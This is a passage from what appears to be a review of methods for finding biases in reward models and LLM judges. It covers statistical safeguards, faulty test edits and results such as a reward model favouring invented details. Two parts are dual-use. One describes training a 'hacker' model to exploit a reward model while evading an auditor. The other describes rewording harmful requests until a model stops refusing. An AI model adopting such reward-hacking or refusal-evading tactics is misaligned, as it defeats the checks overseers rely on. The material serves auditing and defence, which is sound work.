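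The choice of teacher made a bigger difference. The table gives the number of confirmed biases and the judge's average error rate on answers rewritten to show those biases. Without rewriting, the error rates were 41.7% for Llama and 43.4% for Qwen.

| Teacher | Llama-3.1-8B: biases | Error | Qwen2.5-7B: biases | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 29 | 52.5% | 27 | 48.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19 | 53.8% | 19 | 56.5% |
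| GPT-OSS-20B | 9 | 47.7% | 17 | 50.6% |

The two GPT-OSS models fit Lai and colleagues' view that stronger teachers find more biases, although the gap is only 19 biases to 17 when Qwen2.5-7B is the judge. But Qwen2.5-72B found the most biases in both judges, even though it is older than GPT-OSS-120B and not obviously more capable. The biases it found in Qwen2.5-7B were the weakest on average.

The teacher rewrites the answers, names the biases, merges similar names and prepares the final tests, so a difference in the number of biases reported could come from any of these tasks. A teacher that rarely merged similar names would report more biases than one that merged them often, even if both had noticed the same mistakes.

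BiasScope also uses larger tests, with 620 pairs for each candidate, whereas Wang and colleagues use 16 or 32 prompts in a round. If each prompt supplies one pair, a BiasScope test is about 19 times the size of a 32-prompt round. Small tests suit a search that can retest surviving candidates later, but BiasScope accepts a bias permanently after one test, so that test needs to be large.

### Variants of one idea

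Repeated rounds may also produce many versions of the same bias, partly because LLMs tend to return to familiar forms. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had LLMs alter a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change, so selection could not have narrowed the results. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a structure that had already appeared. Most of the variation came from swapping details, such as "left" for "right", within the same structure. An older method that replaces random parts of a program did not show comparable repetition.

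Wang and colleagues' search is less prone to this problem, because it has only four rounds of variation and the LLM is shown which attributes are already in the population. But their Pareto selection ignores what an attribute is about. If the target favours odd spacing, then double spaces, triple spaces and spaces before commas could take up many of the 16 places, since an LLM might reasonably treat these as different attributes and not merge them. DABS would penalise the similarity, but only after the search.

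A search for the single strongest attack tends to return many variants of one strategy, as Shihab and Afrin (2026) point out in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*. They address this during selection by applying quality-diversity search to reward models that score each step of a chain of reasoning. Their search divides possible edits into a grid of five kinds and five sizes, and keeps the strongest edit in each of the 25 cells. A new edit competes only with the edit currently in its cell.

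A search for biases could have cells for formatting, tone, claims about the assistant itself and the use of evidence. Even high-scoring attributes about spacing couldn't then displace the best candidate about invented evidence. However, some of the search budget would go to cells where the target has no bias worth finding. Someone also has to choose the cells in advance, and Shihab and Afrin acknowledge that entirely new kinds of edit may fall outside their grid. Testing from a list of named biases has a similar weakness, though broad categories are less restrictive.

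### Narrow topics and mixed prompts

The searcher must also decide which prompts to use. Suppose a target adds 2 points for some attribute on one of 20 topics and nothing on the others. On an even mixture of the topics, R(A) is only 0.1, which is hard to distinguish from zero with 32 prompts. If the search used only prompts on the right topic, R(A) would be 2.

BiasScope's results show the same dilution. Rewriting wrong answers to show "action bias" raised Qwen3-8B's error rate on reasoning questions by 9.5 points, from 35.8% to 45.3%. On code, knowledge and mathematics, the increase was between 1.4 and 2.7 points. The overall increase was 3.8 points, and it would have been smaller with fewer reasoning questions in the mixture.

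Searching each topic separately requires more candidates in total. At 320 candidates per topic, Wang and colleagues' 20 topics require 6,400, and separate searches may keep finding the same bias if it affects every topic. The results also apply only to the topic searched until someone tests the attribute elsewhere, as Wang and colleagues later did with triple spaces. A sensible compromise might be to search a broad mixture of topics first for general biases, then separately search the topics where a mistaken preference would do the most harm.

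### Training a model against the target

All of these searches refine descriptions. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, instead train a model to write answers that exploit the target. The target is a reward model that stays fixed throughout. One model, the hacker, learns by reinforcement learning to write answers that get high scores. A second, the auditor, learns to tell exploitative answers from good ones by examining the reward model's activations. The hacker's reward for an answer y to a prompt q is

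r(q, y) + λ log a(q, y),

where a is the auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine, and λ sets how much this counts. If λ is 1, an answer that the auditor considers 90% likely to be genuine loses about 0.1 points, and one it considers 10% likely loses 2.3. The hacker therefore has to find high-scoring answers that also get past the auditor, while the auditor trains on the hacker's latest attempts. A further penalty keeps the hacker's writing close to ordinary text.

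This approach has a clear advantage over tests on edited answers because the hacker's answers are ones that a model learned to write to get a high score. A model in training might never write the edited answers.

The method produces example answers and a detector, but no written description of what the reward model overrates. The auditor separates genuine answers from exploitative ones well. In a test on 1,000 answers with similarly high rewards, its average score was 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploitative ones. A developer can use those scores to reduce the reward for suspicious answers. However, the auditor needs access to the reward model's activations, whereas Wang and colleagues' search needs only the reward model's scores. Beigi and colleagues tested the method on three known problems, including sycophancy and length bias, so their experiments don't show whether it would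 reveal an unfamiliar one.

The two approaches could work together. GPT-4 scored the same 1,000 answers from their text alone, without activations, and gave the genuine ones an average of 0.78 and the exploitative ones 0.34. Much of the difference is therefore visible in the wording, so an LLM could try to describe it. A search could add the hacker's answers to the samples it draws its first candidates from, then test the resulting descriptions on counterfactual pairs as usual.

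## Telling real biases from chance and faulty tests

A search ends with a short list of attributes that scored well. Some may have scored well by luck, and others because the rewriter's edits changed something besides the attribute. Retesting on new prompts will usually expose the lucky results, but faulty edits are likely to raise scores on the new prompts too.

### Why a large search produces false finds

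Suppose a search tests 320 attributes per topic, as Wang and colleagues did, on a reward model that has no biases. If each attribute has a 5% chance of passing the test, about 16 will pass. Over 20 topics, that makes about 320 false positives, each with a plausible description and a good score.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as strong as the observed one if the attribute had no effect. With 320 tests, an attribute needs an original p-value below 0.05/320, or about 0.00016, to pass at the 5% level. The chance that at least one attribute with no effect passes is then at most 5%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out the same problem in comparisons of language models. Comparing every pair of 20 models takes 190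 tests, and earlier work found that uncorrected tests produce unstable rankings and too many false discoveries.

Selection also exaggerates effect sizes. A measured effect is the true effect plus an error that depends on which prompts were sampled, and the candidates with the largest measured effects tend to have positive errors. In Wang and colleagues' sample of 240, triple spaces raised the score on political questions by 1.39 ± 0.31 points, which implies that the change had a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. With only 32 prompts, the standard error of the average would be 2.4/√32, or about 0.42. If other attributes vary as much, the highest-scoring of 320 attributes with no effect would typically measure about 2.9 standard errors above zero, or 1.2 points, which is almost as large as the real effect of triple spaces.

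A pass mark also leads to exaggerated estimates of real effects when the data are noisy, as *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* explains. Suppose an attribute really adds 0.3 points. With a standard error of 0.42, its measured effect must be at least 0.69 to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level, which is more than twice the true effect. Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse. The effect tends to shrink when it is measured again on new prompts, because the new error is as likely to be negative as positive.

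Other fields have measured this shrinkage. *The projack* discusses ten genetic markers for psoriasis that were among the most significant of 480,000 tested. In a larger second sample, all ten had weaker effects. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* reports that when 26 experiments were repeated, the average effect was 45% of the original. The 14 that replicated successfully showed about 70% of their original effects. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies the idea to LLM leaderboards, where the winning model's raw score overstates its ability. A statistical correction reduces the inflation, but models with nearly equal scores remain hard to rank.

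An individual effect can still be larger in the final test than in the search. Triple spaces added 0.41 points on 32 prompts during the search and 1.00 to 1.27 points on the final test set, depending on the rewriter.

### Wang and colleagues' safeguards

Wang and colleagues put the survivors of each search through five further steps:

1. **Held-out prompts.** The ten candidates left for each topic go through a new test on prompts that the search rounds did not use.
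2. **Three rewriters.** GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast all write test pairs.
3. **One-sided tests with a Bonferroni correction.** The program pools the three rewriters' results and tests whether R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5. Both corrected p-values must be below 0.05. Typically between zero and five candidates per topic pass.
4. **A manual check.** Wang and colleagues remove duplicates and any attributes that people would not find undesirable.
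5. **An unseen test set.** The remaining candidates face a last set of prompts, with a stricter threshold of p = 0.01.

The correction in step 3 counts only the ten candidates that reach validation, not all 320. This is legitimate because the validation prompts were not used to eliminate the other 310, so an attribute that reached the last ten by luck has no advantage on them. With ten candidates, each needs an uncorrected p-value below 0.005, so even if all 200 candidates from the 20 topics were false, on average no more than one would pass. Wang and colleagues say the correction may be too conservative, but they consider eliminating false positives more important.

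That calculation assumes independent observations, but all three rewriters edit the same answers, and the resulting score changes are correlated. If the pooled test counts three edits of one answer as three independent observations, its p-values will be too small. With a correlation of 0.5 between rewriters, for example, the true standard error would be about 1.4 times the calculated one.

The final test avoids this problem by analysing each rewriter's pairs separately, which gives three p-values for the reward model and three for the judge. For each set of three, the program doubles the middle p-value, a procedure known as a partial conjunction test. A low result means the effect appears with at least two of the three rewriters. The program then multiplies this result by 17, the number of candidates in the final test.

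One of the 17 was a "Notes:" section in the comments that document Python functions. It raised the reward model's score by 0.77, 0.56 and 0.26 points with the three rewriters. The middle p-value was about 0.0022, so the corrected value is

0.0022 × 2 × 17 ≈ 0.07,

which is well above 0.01. The effect may still be real, since the average score went up with every rewriter, but it fails the strict threshold.

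The 17 candidates came from seven of the 20 topics. Ten passed for both the reward model and the reference judge. Two failed only on the reward model's scores, three only on the judge's verdicts, and two on both. If the assumptions behind the tests hold, the chance that any candidate passed by luck is at most 1%.

A bias could fail even when the target's preference was real. The phrase "Hope this helps!" raised the reward model's score by about 0.9 points with every rewriter, far more than chance could explain. It failed because the judge had no preference, and the phrase's win rate was 0.50 with all three rewriters.

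The search also appears to have selected for quirks in how GPT-5-mini rewrites text. Averaged over the 17 candidates, GPT-5-mini's edits added 2.0 points, Claude Haiku's 1.3 and Grok's 0.8. GPT-5-mini may simply make stronger edits, but it was also the only rewriter in the search rounds. An attribute was therefore more likely to pass those rounds if GPT-5-mini's edits also changed something else that raised the reward model's score. The gap was largest for the preference for long bullets in lists of TikTok ideas, which added 6.4 points with GPT-5-mini, 0.3 with Claude Haiku and 1.0 with Grok. This candidate failed the final test, though with GPT-5-mini alone it would have had the largest effect of the 17.

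Two of the ten that passed have a related weakness. The program tests the reward model and the judge separately, so different pairs of rewriters can supply the evidence for each. On conspiracy theories, the advice to document observations or gather evidence gave these results:

| Rewriter | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | +1.73 | 0.32 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +2.08 | 0.55 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.17 | 0.11 |

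In pairs edited by GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku, the reward model favoured answers with the advice, while in pairs edited by GPT-5-mini and Grok, the judge favoured answers without it. The attribute therefore passed both tests, although only GPT-5-mini's pairs met both parts of the definition of a bias. Describing common mistakes that lead to discovery, in answers about unethical behaviour, shows the same pattern. A stricter test would require pairs from at least two rewriters to meet both parts of the definition. The other eight attributes would pass.

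### Accepting any rise in errors

BiasScope also tests its candidate biases on new data, drawing them from mistakes on RewardBench and testing them on JudgeBench. But Lai and colleagues apply no significance test, and they accept a candidate if the judge's error rate rises at all.

As a judge, Qwen3-8B was wrong on 36.7% of the roughly 620 original pairs. After the teacher model rewrote the wrong answers to test each bias, the error rate was 37.1% for "moral licensing", 37.5% for "stereotype bias" and 43.5% for "length bias". BiasScope accepted all three, although the first two increases were under one percentage point and could be due to chance.

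To see which increases could be luck, it helps to count the individual verdicts that changed. Some will have gone from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, and the error rate shows only the difference between the two. Lai and colleagues give error rates but not the number of changed verdicts, so suppose it was 15%, or 93 of the 620. That is close to the share of verdicts GPT-4-Turbo changed when Ye and colleagues simply repeated the question. If a rewrite has no real effect, each change is equally likely to go in either direction. The net number of extra errors then has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of

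√93 ≈ 9.6 pairs, or about 1.6 percentage points.

| Candidate | Rise in error rate | Extra errors | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral licensing | 0.4 points | 2 or 3 | 0.3 |
| Stereotype bias | 0.8 points | 5 | 0.5 |
| Length bias | 6.8 points | 42 | 4.4 |

The first two increases could easily be due to chance. An increase of 4.4 standard deviations would happen by luck about once in 200,000 tests, so the rewriting for length bias clearly had an effect. These conclusions don't depend much on the assumption that 93 verdicts changed. If 200 had changed, the increase for length bias would still be 3.0 standard deviations. The five extra errors for stereotype bias would be convincing only if hardly any other verdicts had changed.

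The baseline also changed. BiasScope remeasured the error rate on the original pairs in each round and got 36.7%, 36.6%, 37.1% and 37.1%. The judge's verdicts varied slightly even though Lai and colleagues fixed the random seeds and set the model to always choose its most likely next word. In the third round, BiasScope would have rejected moral licensing, because the same 37.1% error rate would only have equalled the baseline.

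With 93 changed verdicts and no real effect, a rise is as likely as a fall, so the rule would accept half of all candidates that have no effect. With an even number such as 92, changes in the two directions can cancel out, which lowers the share to about 46%. The true share is probably higher, because any rewriting by the teacher may make a wrong answer more persuasive.

Chance alone cannot explain BiasScope's results as a whole. If none of its candidate biases had any effect, those that passed by chance would show an average rise of only about 1.2 points. The averages for the seven judges ranged from 4.5 to 10.8 points. These averages are somewhat inflated, because BiasScope used the same JudgeBench pairs to choose which candidates to accept.

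Correcting for multiple testing would shorten the list. Lai and colleagues do not report how many candidates they tested. If they tested 50 for Qwen3-8B, a Bonferroni correction would require an increase of about 3.1 standard deviations. Under the same assumption about changed verdicts, nine of the 14 accepted biases would pass, while moral licensing, stereotype, action, formatting and numerical bias would not. Some of those five may be real but too weak for a test of this size to confirm. If 15% of verdicts change, a tester would need about 13,500 pairs for a rise of one percentage point to be three standard deviations from zero.

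The rule also makes it hard to interpret the number of biases found. Lai and colleagues ran one round of BiasScope on different amounts of data from another benchmark, RM-Bench, which has about 9,000 pairs. When they increased the data from a quarter of the set to all of it, the number of confirmed biases rose from 12 to 27 for Mistral-7B, from 11 to 21 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 14 to 22 for Qwen2.5-7B. They conclude that larger datasets help uncover more biases. That may be true, but more data also gives the teacher more mistakes to turn into candidates. Because the rule accepts half of the useless candidates, the list would grow even if none of the extra candidates were real biases.

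### When the test is at fault

Statistical tests can't detect a faulty edit. In Wang and colleagues' final test, adding a suggestion to speak with a mental health professional raised the reward model's score, with a corrected p-value of around 10⁻³⁹. The increase was clearly not due to chance, but it could have come from either the advice itself or the presence of an extra sentence after a curt refusal.

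*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, October 2026) offers some evidence from a neighbouring field on how common such faults are among apparent discoveries. The study tested how Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 respond to users, not how they perform as judges, but its method resembles a bias search. A program edits texts, runs the model on both versions and flags changes in behaviour that look like failures.

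Moshood and colleagues started from the models' system cards, in which developers describe how a model behaves and what risks it poses. The two cards contained 56 claims about safety in the areas under study, 29 of which could be tested by prompting the model. The researchers selected 97 harmful requests that a model should refuse from the benchmark SORRY-Bench. A program reworded them in seven ways, for example by replacing words with near-synonyms, deleting an adverb or substituting one social group for another. Each edit was meant to leave the request as harmful as before. Automatic filters then removed edits that failed checks of grammar, naturalness or, for most edits, similarity of meaning, leaving 1,836 edited requests.

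Three classifier models labelled each response as a refusal or as compliance by majority vote. The program flagged the 312 cases in which the model had refused the original request but complied with the edited one.

Three researchers then reviewed every flagged case. They checked whether the edited request kept the harmful intent. If the intent was not clearly lost, they also checked whether the response actually complied. The intent was clearly kept in 88 edits and clearly lost in 159, while the rest were unclear or divided the reviewers. Among the 135 cases where the intent was intact or unclear, 94 responses did not comply. Only 19 of the 312 cases (6.1%) passed both checks.

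In a sample of 150 from all the edited requests, 89.3% kept the harmful intent, but only 28.2% of the flagged ones did. This is because a model should comply with a request that an edit has made harmless, so faulty edits were far more likely to produce an apparent failure.

The same can happen in a bias search. Suppose 16 of 320 candidates have faulty edits that raise the score, and six are real biases. If all 22 pass, 73% of them come from faulty edits, even though 95% of the candidates had sound edits. The high average ratings for Wang and colleagues' rewrites are therefore weak evidence about the pairs with the largest score changes, which are the ones a person should inspect.

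Moshood and colleagues ran each flagged request four more times, and the classifiers labelled about 80% of the new responses as compliance. These repeats would not have revealed the problem, because a request that has lost its harmful intent will keep getting helpful answers.

The 6.1% figure is approximate, since the reviewers agreed only moderately on the flagged cases. It also does not apply directly to bias searches, because many of the false alarms came from the classifiers misclassifying responses, whereas a reward model's score needs no interpretation. The low share of sound edits among the flagged cases is more relevant, because a bias search also relies on automatic edits and selects the ones with the biggest effects.

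Lai and colleagues' results may show the same pattern. To build their harder version of JudgeBench, they kept 1,341 rewritten pairs on which another judge, Qwen3-32B, was wrong in both orders. People then reviewed these pairs, with help from several LLMs on ambiguous cases, and 163 (12%) were removed because the two answers agreed. In an earlier check of rewritten pairs that no judge had filtered, the figure was 8.5%. The two checks used different reviewers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

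Automatic validation, such as the GPT-5.2 checks in SANE, can remove some bad tests with little effort. But all 312 flagged cases in Moshood and colleagues' study had already passed automatic filters, so checking with a model is a poor substitute for reading the pairs.

### What to report for each bias

Readers need enough information to rule out both chance and a faulty test. The table lists the minimum they need, with Wang and colleagues' results for triple spaces as an example.

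| Information | Triple spaces |
|---|---|
| The attribute and the prompts it applies to | Three spaces between words, on requests for the assistant's political opinions |
| Number of candidates tested | 320 in the search for this topic, 10 at validation, 17 in the final test across all topics |
| Effect on prompts that played no part in the selection, for each rewriter | +1.27 ± 0.30, +1.20 ± 0.29 and +1.00 ± 0.52 points |
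| Result from the reference standard | Judge's win rate of 0.02 with each rewriter |
| p-value after correction | About 5 × 10⁻¹³ for the reward model, and far smaller for the judge |
| Effect of a neutral rewrite | No neutral rewrite; the comparison is with the original answer |
| Pairs that people inspected, and how many were sound | Three example pairs in an appendix, but no count |

For a judge tested on labelled answers, the effect would be the rise in the error rate and the number of verdicts that changed in each direction. The gaps in the last two rows matter little for triple spaces, because anyone can see what the edit changed, but a reader would need the missing information in both rows for an attribute such as an invented quotation or a piece of advice.

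## What the searches have found

The most detailed findings come from two searches. Wang and colleagues examined Skywork-V2-8B, then among the best open-weight reward models. Lai and colleagues ran BiasScope on seven open LLM judges. The list of biases found in the reward model is shorter but easier to act on, because nearly every entry is something a rewriter can add to a text.

### The reward model's preferences

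Wang and colleagues first checked two formatting preferences that earlier work had reported in other reward models. On a broad mix of prompts, bold text added 0.39 points to Skywork's score, which by the Bradley–Terry formula gives the bold version a 60% chance of being preferred to the plain one. Lists added 0.02 points on the same mix but 2.30 points on how-to questions, which corresponds to a 91% chance. Numbered steps suit a how-to guide, so the preference for lists may be reasonable.

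Ten attributes from the open search passed the final test. The table shows the eight for which pairs from at least two rewriters met both parts of the definition of a bias. R(A) and J(A) are averages over the three rewriters. The last column gives the larger of the two corrected p-values, one for the reward model's scores and one for the judge's verdicts.

| Prompts | Attribute | R(A) | J(A) | p |
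|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | Suggests a mental health professional if the topic causes distress | 2.82 | 0.21 | 9 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| The model's consciousness | Explains technical terms in brackets | 1.72 | 0.34 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Unethical behaviour | Adds a checklist for reporting it to the platform or police | 1.47 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Political opinions | Opens by claiming to be objective and free of political bias | 1.27 | 0.39 | 0.0002 |
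| Made-up events | Quotes a named official or agency, with no source | 1.21 | 0.13 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Political opinions | Puts three spaces between words | 1.16 | 0.02 | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| The model's consciousness | Claims to learn continuously | 0.79 | 0.12 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Conspiracy theories | Says that vigilance shows responsible scepticism | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.004 |

A small p-value doesn't mean a strong bias. The reporting checklist adds nearly twice as many points as the claim to learn continuously, but its effect varies much more from answer to answer, so the evidence for it is weaker.

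Three of the eight attributes are false statements or ones the assistant can't support: the unsourced quotation, the claim to learn continuously and the claim to be free of political bias. Other searches found similar preferences. The reward model that He et al. studied favoured made-up confidence percentages, and BiasScope reported that Qwen2.5-1.5B favours answers that offer to do things the assistant can't, such as adding a calendar reminder. The BiasScope finding is weaker evidence because the paper confirmed the bias on questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, where answers rarely include such offers.

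The list may also contain fewer separate biases than it seems to. All ten attributes that passed came from five topics: made-up events, the model's consciousness, political opinions, conspiracy theories and unethical behaviour. Cautious models often decline to answer questions on these topics. Wang and colleagues print three example pairs each for the unsourced quotation, the mental health advice and the description of mistakes that lead to discovery. In eight of these nine pairs, the original answer is a refusal or a statement that the model can't provide or verify the information. If Skywork gives bare refusals very low scores, almost any added sentence might raise the score, and several entries in the table would reflect the same preference. Adding a bland sentence of equal length to the same refusals would test this.

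### Triple spaces on other topics

The search found the preference for triple spaces on political questions. Wang and colleagues then tested it on all 20 topics. The score clearly rose on 11 and clearly fell on seven. The other two changes were too close to zero to tell their direction. The table shows nine of the topics.

| Topic | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | +2.37 ± 0.24 |
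| The model's consciousness | +2.31 ± 0.22 |
| Political opinions | +1.39 ± 0.31 |
| Medical advice | +1.09 ± 0.31 |
| How-to guides | +0.25 ± 0.31 |
| School mathematics | −1.42 ± 0.24 |
| Python debugging | −2.20 ± 0.25 |
| Scientific explanations | −2.34 ± 0.37 |
| Workplace emails | −3.68 ± 0.43 |

The average effect of triple spaces over all 20 topics is only 0.07 points. A search on an even mixture of these prompts would probably have dropped them as having no effect, even though they change the score by more than a point on most topics.

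It isn't clear why the direction changes. Extra spaces can break Python code, but that doesn't explain the result for emails, which is the most negative. Another possibility is that odd spacing disguises the standard wording of a refusal or disclaimer that Skywork would otherwise score lower. That would fit the results for conspiracy theories and consciousness, but not the gain of 1.21 points on ideas for TikTok videos. A tester could check this explanation by adding the spaces to refusals and to full answers on the same topic.

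A developer who learned only that Skywork rewards triple spaces would therefore expect the wrong result on nearly half of the topics.

### Invented detail

The name a search gives a bias may also be too narrow. On prompts about plausible events that never happened, two attributes reached the final test. In one, the answer pretends to have run a search and reports the results, and in the other, it quotes a named official. Only the quotation passed, so a reader might conclude that Skywork favors quotations in particular.

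Wang and colleagues suspected a more general preference for invented details, so they wrote a broader description themselves before seeing the results on the test set. Invented detail added 2.52 points, compared with 1.10 to 1.29 for the quotation, depending on the rewriter. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a 2.52-point gap gives the answer with the invented detail a 93% chance of winning, but the reference judge preferred that answer only 15.6% of the time.

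The quotation bias was real, but it was apparently one example of a wider bias. A reward model trained to reject unsourced quotations might still reward invented dates, statistics and search results. Wang and colleagues advise people to read the attributes and the pairs at the end of a search, because a description can identify only a special case of the real bias or something merely correlated with it.

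The broader name "invented detail" could also be wrong, because the rewriter chooses which details to invent and the result of 2.52 could come mostly from one kind. Testing several kinds separately, such as a date, a statistic and a quotation, would help. If they all raised the score by similar amounts, the name would be a good description.

### Seven judges

BiasScope searched for biases in judges with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. For each judge, the table gives the number of biases BiasScope accepted and the judge's error rate on JudgeBench, averaged over those biases.

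| Judge | Accepted biases | Original error | Error with biases | Rise (points) | Rise in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48 | 48.6% | 53.1% | 4.5 | 10.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 41 | 43.9% | 51.2% | 7.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29 | 41.7% | 52.5% | 10.8 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 | 43.4% | 48.1% | 4.7 | 12.7 |
| InternLM3-8B | 19 | 45.3% | 50.7% | 5.4 | 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 | 37.7% | 47.8% | 10.1 | 9.9 |
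| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 36.9% | 42.7% | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| Average | 28 | 42.5% | 49.4% | 6.9 | 11.1 |

Among the three Qwen2.5 models, the number of accepted biases falls from 48 to 27 to 19 as the models get larger. Lai and colleagues conclude that stronger judges are more stable and less affected by bias, but the error rates don't support this. The error rate of the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, rises by 10.1 points, more than twice as much as either smaller model's. This is partly because it had more correct verdicts to lose, but it also lost a larger share of them, a net 16% compared with 8% to 9% for the smaller models. The smaller models' average increases may also be lower because their longer lists include many weak biases, some of which may have passed by chance.

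Error rates rose most in mathematics, by an average of 11.1 points, compared with 6.8 for code, 6.1 for knowledge and 5.5 for reasoning. Every judge made its fewest errors in mathematics on the original pairs, so Lai and colleagues suggest that bias has more influence where the original task is easy. Part of the difference again arises because the judges had more correct verdicts to lose in mathematics, where they got 68% of the original pairs right, compared with 57.5% overall. They lost 16% of their correct verdicts in mathematics and 12% overall, a smaller gap than between the error-rate rises of 11.1 points in mathematics and 6.9 overall. Qwen3-8B was an exception, as its error rate rose least in mathematics.

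### Labels that don't say what to change

One of the strongest biases that BiasScope found in Qwen3-8B is "accuracy bias", which raised the error rate from 36.7% to 46.4%. The rise is too large to be luck, but a developer can't tell from the name what went wrong. A judge should prefer accurate answers, and the rewritten answers in these pairs are still wrong. The teacher may have added precise figures, or a final line claiming to have checked the result. The developer would have to read the rewritten answers to find out.

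Other names, like the "algorithm misidentification bias" found in Qwen2.5-1.5B, describe a flaw in the judge's reasoning rather than a feature of the answer. BiasScope reported "speciesism" for Mistral-7B because the judge assumed that a pufferfish lacks the qualities needed for public office. It also accepted "confirmation bias" for several judges.

The list for Qwen2.5-1.5B also contains opposites, such as preferences for both simpler and more complex explanations, and for both novel solutions and familiar techniques. BiasScope tests each label by rewriting the wrong answers in the whole test set. If making the answers simpler and making them more complex both cause more errors, the increase is more likely due to something the two rewrites share, such as more persuasive reasoning, than to the judge preferring both clarity and detail.

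Even the definition of length bias in the starting library covers a preference for longer "(or shorter)" answers, so a rewriter could follow it by making an answer either longer or shorter.

With a useful label, two people should be able to agree on whether an answer has the attribute, and the effect should be similar when a different model does the rewriting. The label "triple spaces" easily meets both criteria. BiasScope uses the same teacher model to name each bias and to write the answers that test it, so its results don't show whether another model would interpret "accuracy bias" the same way.

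### JudgeBench-Pro

Lai and colleagues used their findings to build JudgeBench-Pro, a harder version of JudgeBench. They had the teacher rewrite the wrong answer in each of the 620 original pairs ten times, once for each of ten biases found in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which produced 6,200 pairs. They kept the 1,341 pairs that Qwen3-32B judged incorrectly whichever answer came first, and 1,178 remained after four trained annotators reviewed them.

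The annotators agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. Lai and colleagues then tested five larger models.

| Judge | Error on JudgeBench | Error on JudgeBench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4% | 67.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 27.4% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4% | 47.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 11.9% | 20.4% |

Three of the five were wrong more than half the time. (The paper's introduction says that four performed at or below chance, which seems to include DeepSeek-V3.1, whose error rate was 47.5%.) The average error rate rose by 25.9 points.

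These figures don't show how often judges err in ordinary use, because the test contains only pairs that Qwen3-32B had already judged incorrectly. Suppose another judge is wrong on 30% of the full set of 6,200 rewritten pairs (1,860). If its mistakes overlap with Qwen3-32B's, it might be wrong on 1,000 of the 1,341 selected pairs (75%) and 860 of the other 4,859 (18%). GPT-4o's 74.7% error rate on the selected pairs could likewise come with a much lower rate on the full set.

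The filter also favours questions that were already hard. If Qwen3-32B would have misjudged a pair without any rewriting, up to ten versions of it can end up in JudgeBench-Pro. The 25.9-point increase therefore combines the effect of the biases with the effect of choosing harder questions. A tester could separate the two by running each judge on the original versions of the same 1,178 pairs.

Judges evidently differ a great deal in how susceptible they are to these rewrites. Doubao, a model from ByteDance, correctly judged most of the rewritten answers that Qwen3-32B misjudged. On the reasoning questions, Doubao's error rate fell from 5.3% on the original benchmark to 2.0% on the rewritten answers, while GPT-4o's rose from 42.3% to 80.7%.

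### Newer judges

The five models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. Because of the cost, Lai and colleagues also did not run the full search on any closed model. BiasScope's lists are therefore weak evidence about the biases of the best judges of late 2026.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) includes newer judges, but it tests them on an accuracy-classification task, not for bias. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 96.5% of all items but only 70.2% of those classed as ambiguous. The ambiguous items made up roughly 8% of the test and accounted for 42 of Haiku's 63 errors. DeepSeek V4 Pro shows the same pattern, with 96.4% overall and 72.5% on the ambiguous items. In a benchmark of only the ambiguous items, both judges would seem to be wrong more than a quarter of the time.

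Other recent papers test newer judges for known biases. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) compares six judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4, on nine biases from Ye and colleagues' list. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests three frontier models on seven types of bias.

### Retraining the judges

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* also tests two remedies that need no training. One warns the judge about a specific bias before it decides, and the other has the judge criticise and revise its own verdict. The paper reports that such remedies work across model families and types of bias. However, the warning depends on a clear description of the bias. A developer could warn a judge about unsourced quotations, but a warning about "accuracy bias" might make its verdicts worse.

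Lai and colleagues retrained two of their judges instead. They had the teacher rewrite the rejected answers in UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs, to show the biases found in each judge. They then used direct preference optimisation to train each judge to favour the better answers over the rewritten ones. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each judge on the original pairs. The table gives error rates on RewardBench.

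| Judge | Training data | Hard chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 35.7% | 10.9% | 13.6% | 14.3% |
| | Ordinary pairs | 44.2% | 16.1% | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| | Pairs with biases | 35.5% | 5.1% | 20.2% | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 46.0% | 22.2% | 13.5% | 21.5% |
| | Ordinary pairs | 49.5% | 21.8% | 17.8% | 23.2% |
| | Pairs with biases | 48.4% | 18.1% | 15.4% | 20.3% |

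Training on the pairs with biases gave better results than training on the ordinary pairs, by 7.3 points for Mistral and 2.9 for Llama. But ordinary training had made both judges worse, so the gains over no training were only 1.0 and 1.2 points. These gains came mainly from reasoning questions. Both judges made more errors on safety than before training, with Mistral's safety error rate rising from 13.6% to 20.2%.

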